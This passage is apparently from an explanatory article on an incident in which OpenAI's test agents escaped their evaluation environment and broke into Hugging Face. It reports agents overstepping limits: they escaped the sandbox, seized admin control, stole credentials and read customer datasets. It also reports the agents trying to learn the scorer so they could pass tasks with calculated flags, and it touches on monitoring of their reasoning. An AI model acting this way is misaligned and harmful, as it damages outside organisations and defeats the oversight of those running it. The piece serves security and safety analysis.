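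OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams more access to its models' hacking abilities. Such programmes let a provider keep its filters for everyone else, but an organisation that applies during an attack may have to wait, and a small one may not have the hardware to run a large open model instead.

### How the account changed

The two companies discovered partly by luck that they were investigating the same attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to its own test, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental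 attack*).

OpenAI's report is more precise and says Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. It doesn't say how many others OpenAI had found, or whether they still worked a week after the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

Both companies' accounts changed over the following weeks. In the table, the 21 and 28 July statements come from OpenAI (2026). The 5 August statement comes from a conference talk reported in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

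| Subject | Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | An agent system using an unknown model (16 July) | OpenAI models in a test (21 July) |
| The two ways in | Both ran code (16 July) | The first revealed files, and only the second ran code (27 July) |
| Customer data | Assessment unfinished (16 July) | Five datasets read (27 July) |
| The more capable model | A "pre-release model" (21 July) | An internal prototype never meant for release (28 July) |
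| Other services | Not mentioned (21 July) | Agents used four accounts on four services (28 July) |
| Earlier break-ins | Not mentioned (21 July) | Agents had broken into OpenAI's own testing systems weeks before (5 August) |

The security company Elastic noted the clarification about the two ways in. The clarification matters to other operators because someone who had read only the first report might have looked for flaws that let attackers run code and overlooked the one that revealed files, which gave the agents their first production credentials.

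OpenAI's original statement that its own security team had discovered the activity was true but incomplete. The team's alert came on 19 July, six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report once it had finished its review. Most of the details OpenAI added later reflected badly on it, which makes them easier to believe. The change from "pre-release model" to internal prototype is an exception because it reassured customers that no product about to go on sale had taken part.

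### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face concluded in its second report that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also says they were trying to cheat by finding answers online. METR researchers, who read far more of the agents' reasoning than Hugging Face could, reached a somewhat different conclusion.

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it has broken into a program. Some of the 898 tasks seem impossible. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their logs and reject flags obtained this way.

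According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to get around, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

METR's explanation is based on better evidence about motive, because Hugging Face had to infer the agents' aims from their actions. The stolen files fit both explanations. Which one is right makes little practical difference to Hugging Face, since the agents needed the same access in either case.

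The researchers were independent of OpenAI, with some qualifications. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals in it. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also admit that, while drafting, they were aware that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

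Their study does not confirm the rest of OpenAI's account. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not cover OpenAI's response or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

### Repairs

Hugging Face closed both entry points and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken. It then began replacing others as a precaution and advised users to replace their own tokens. It also tightened admission control on its clusters.

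Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The agents had scattered code from the security test across the company's machines, and some of it was hard to tell from real malware. Staff rebuilt any machine they had doubts about. Rebuilding is expensive, but it is safer than trying to clean a machine that an intruder has fully controlled, because a single hidden program could let the intruder back in.

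A company has to replace credentials as well as rebuild the compromised machine. An intruder who is still on the machine when a key is replaced can read the new one, and rebuilding the machine without changing the key lets the intruder use a copy of it from anywhere.

Neither step changes what a credential can access. A new key that works in every cluster is as dangerous as the old one if somebody steals it. A lasting fix includes separate credentials for each cluster and a block on the internal address that hands out cloud credentials. These measures would limit the damage even if someone found a third flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing, which is quite likely given how many file formats it supports.

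### Criticism of OpenAI

Horatau (2026) calls the episode a major failure of ordinary security practice in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. OpenAI had separated the agents from each other but let them all reach one shared service with a network connection. Horatau argues that security engineers have dealt with this problem for decades and normally design such an environment assuming that something will break out.

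OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were using the shared service to exchange messages and explore the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

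The company responds that its test environment had several layers of protection, and that the agents got past them using previously unknown flaws. It had turned off the models' usual safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full abilities. It accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It has since restricted network access and expanded its monitoring of the models' reasoning, which it says would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

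Unknown flaws are a reasonable excuse for the first escape but a poor one for what happened in July, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents would look for such flaws in that service and could find them. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but it was not entirely unexpected. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), argues that expert assessments and security tests had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack.

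### Criticism of Hugging Face

Hugging Face made the intrusion easier by letting programs that open strangers' files hold production credentials, which gave access to much of the rest of the company. It had a warning in 2024, when somebody got into the system where it stored its users' secrets. Its own recommendations also show that it had no tested model ready to analyse an attack and needed to speed up its weekend alerts.

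The two flaws in dataset processing were new, so Hugging Face had not missed an update that would have fixed them. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that basic security practices alone cannot stop autonomous agents. Hundreds of agents working through the night can try far more combinations of small weaknesses than a human team could. Hugging Face wrote that security "is never finished" and apologised for the disruption.

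The Alliance's argument doesn't excuse how much the credentials could access. Unlike an unknown flaw, their broad access was a matter of design, and it would have helped a patient human intruder just as much. OpenAI's report likewise concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as important against agents as against people.

### The question of prosecution

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the authorities before it knew who was behind it. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

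The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He also compared the intrusion to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet and led to a conviction under the same law.

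The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program on purpose, knowing that it would enter other people's computers. The law's main offences require intentional access, and nothing in either company's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended its models to enter Hugging Face. Carelessness may be easier to prove, but Hugging Face would normally have to bring a civil claim for its losses.
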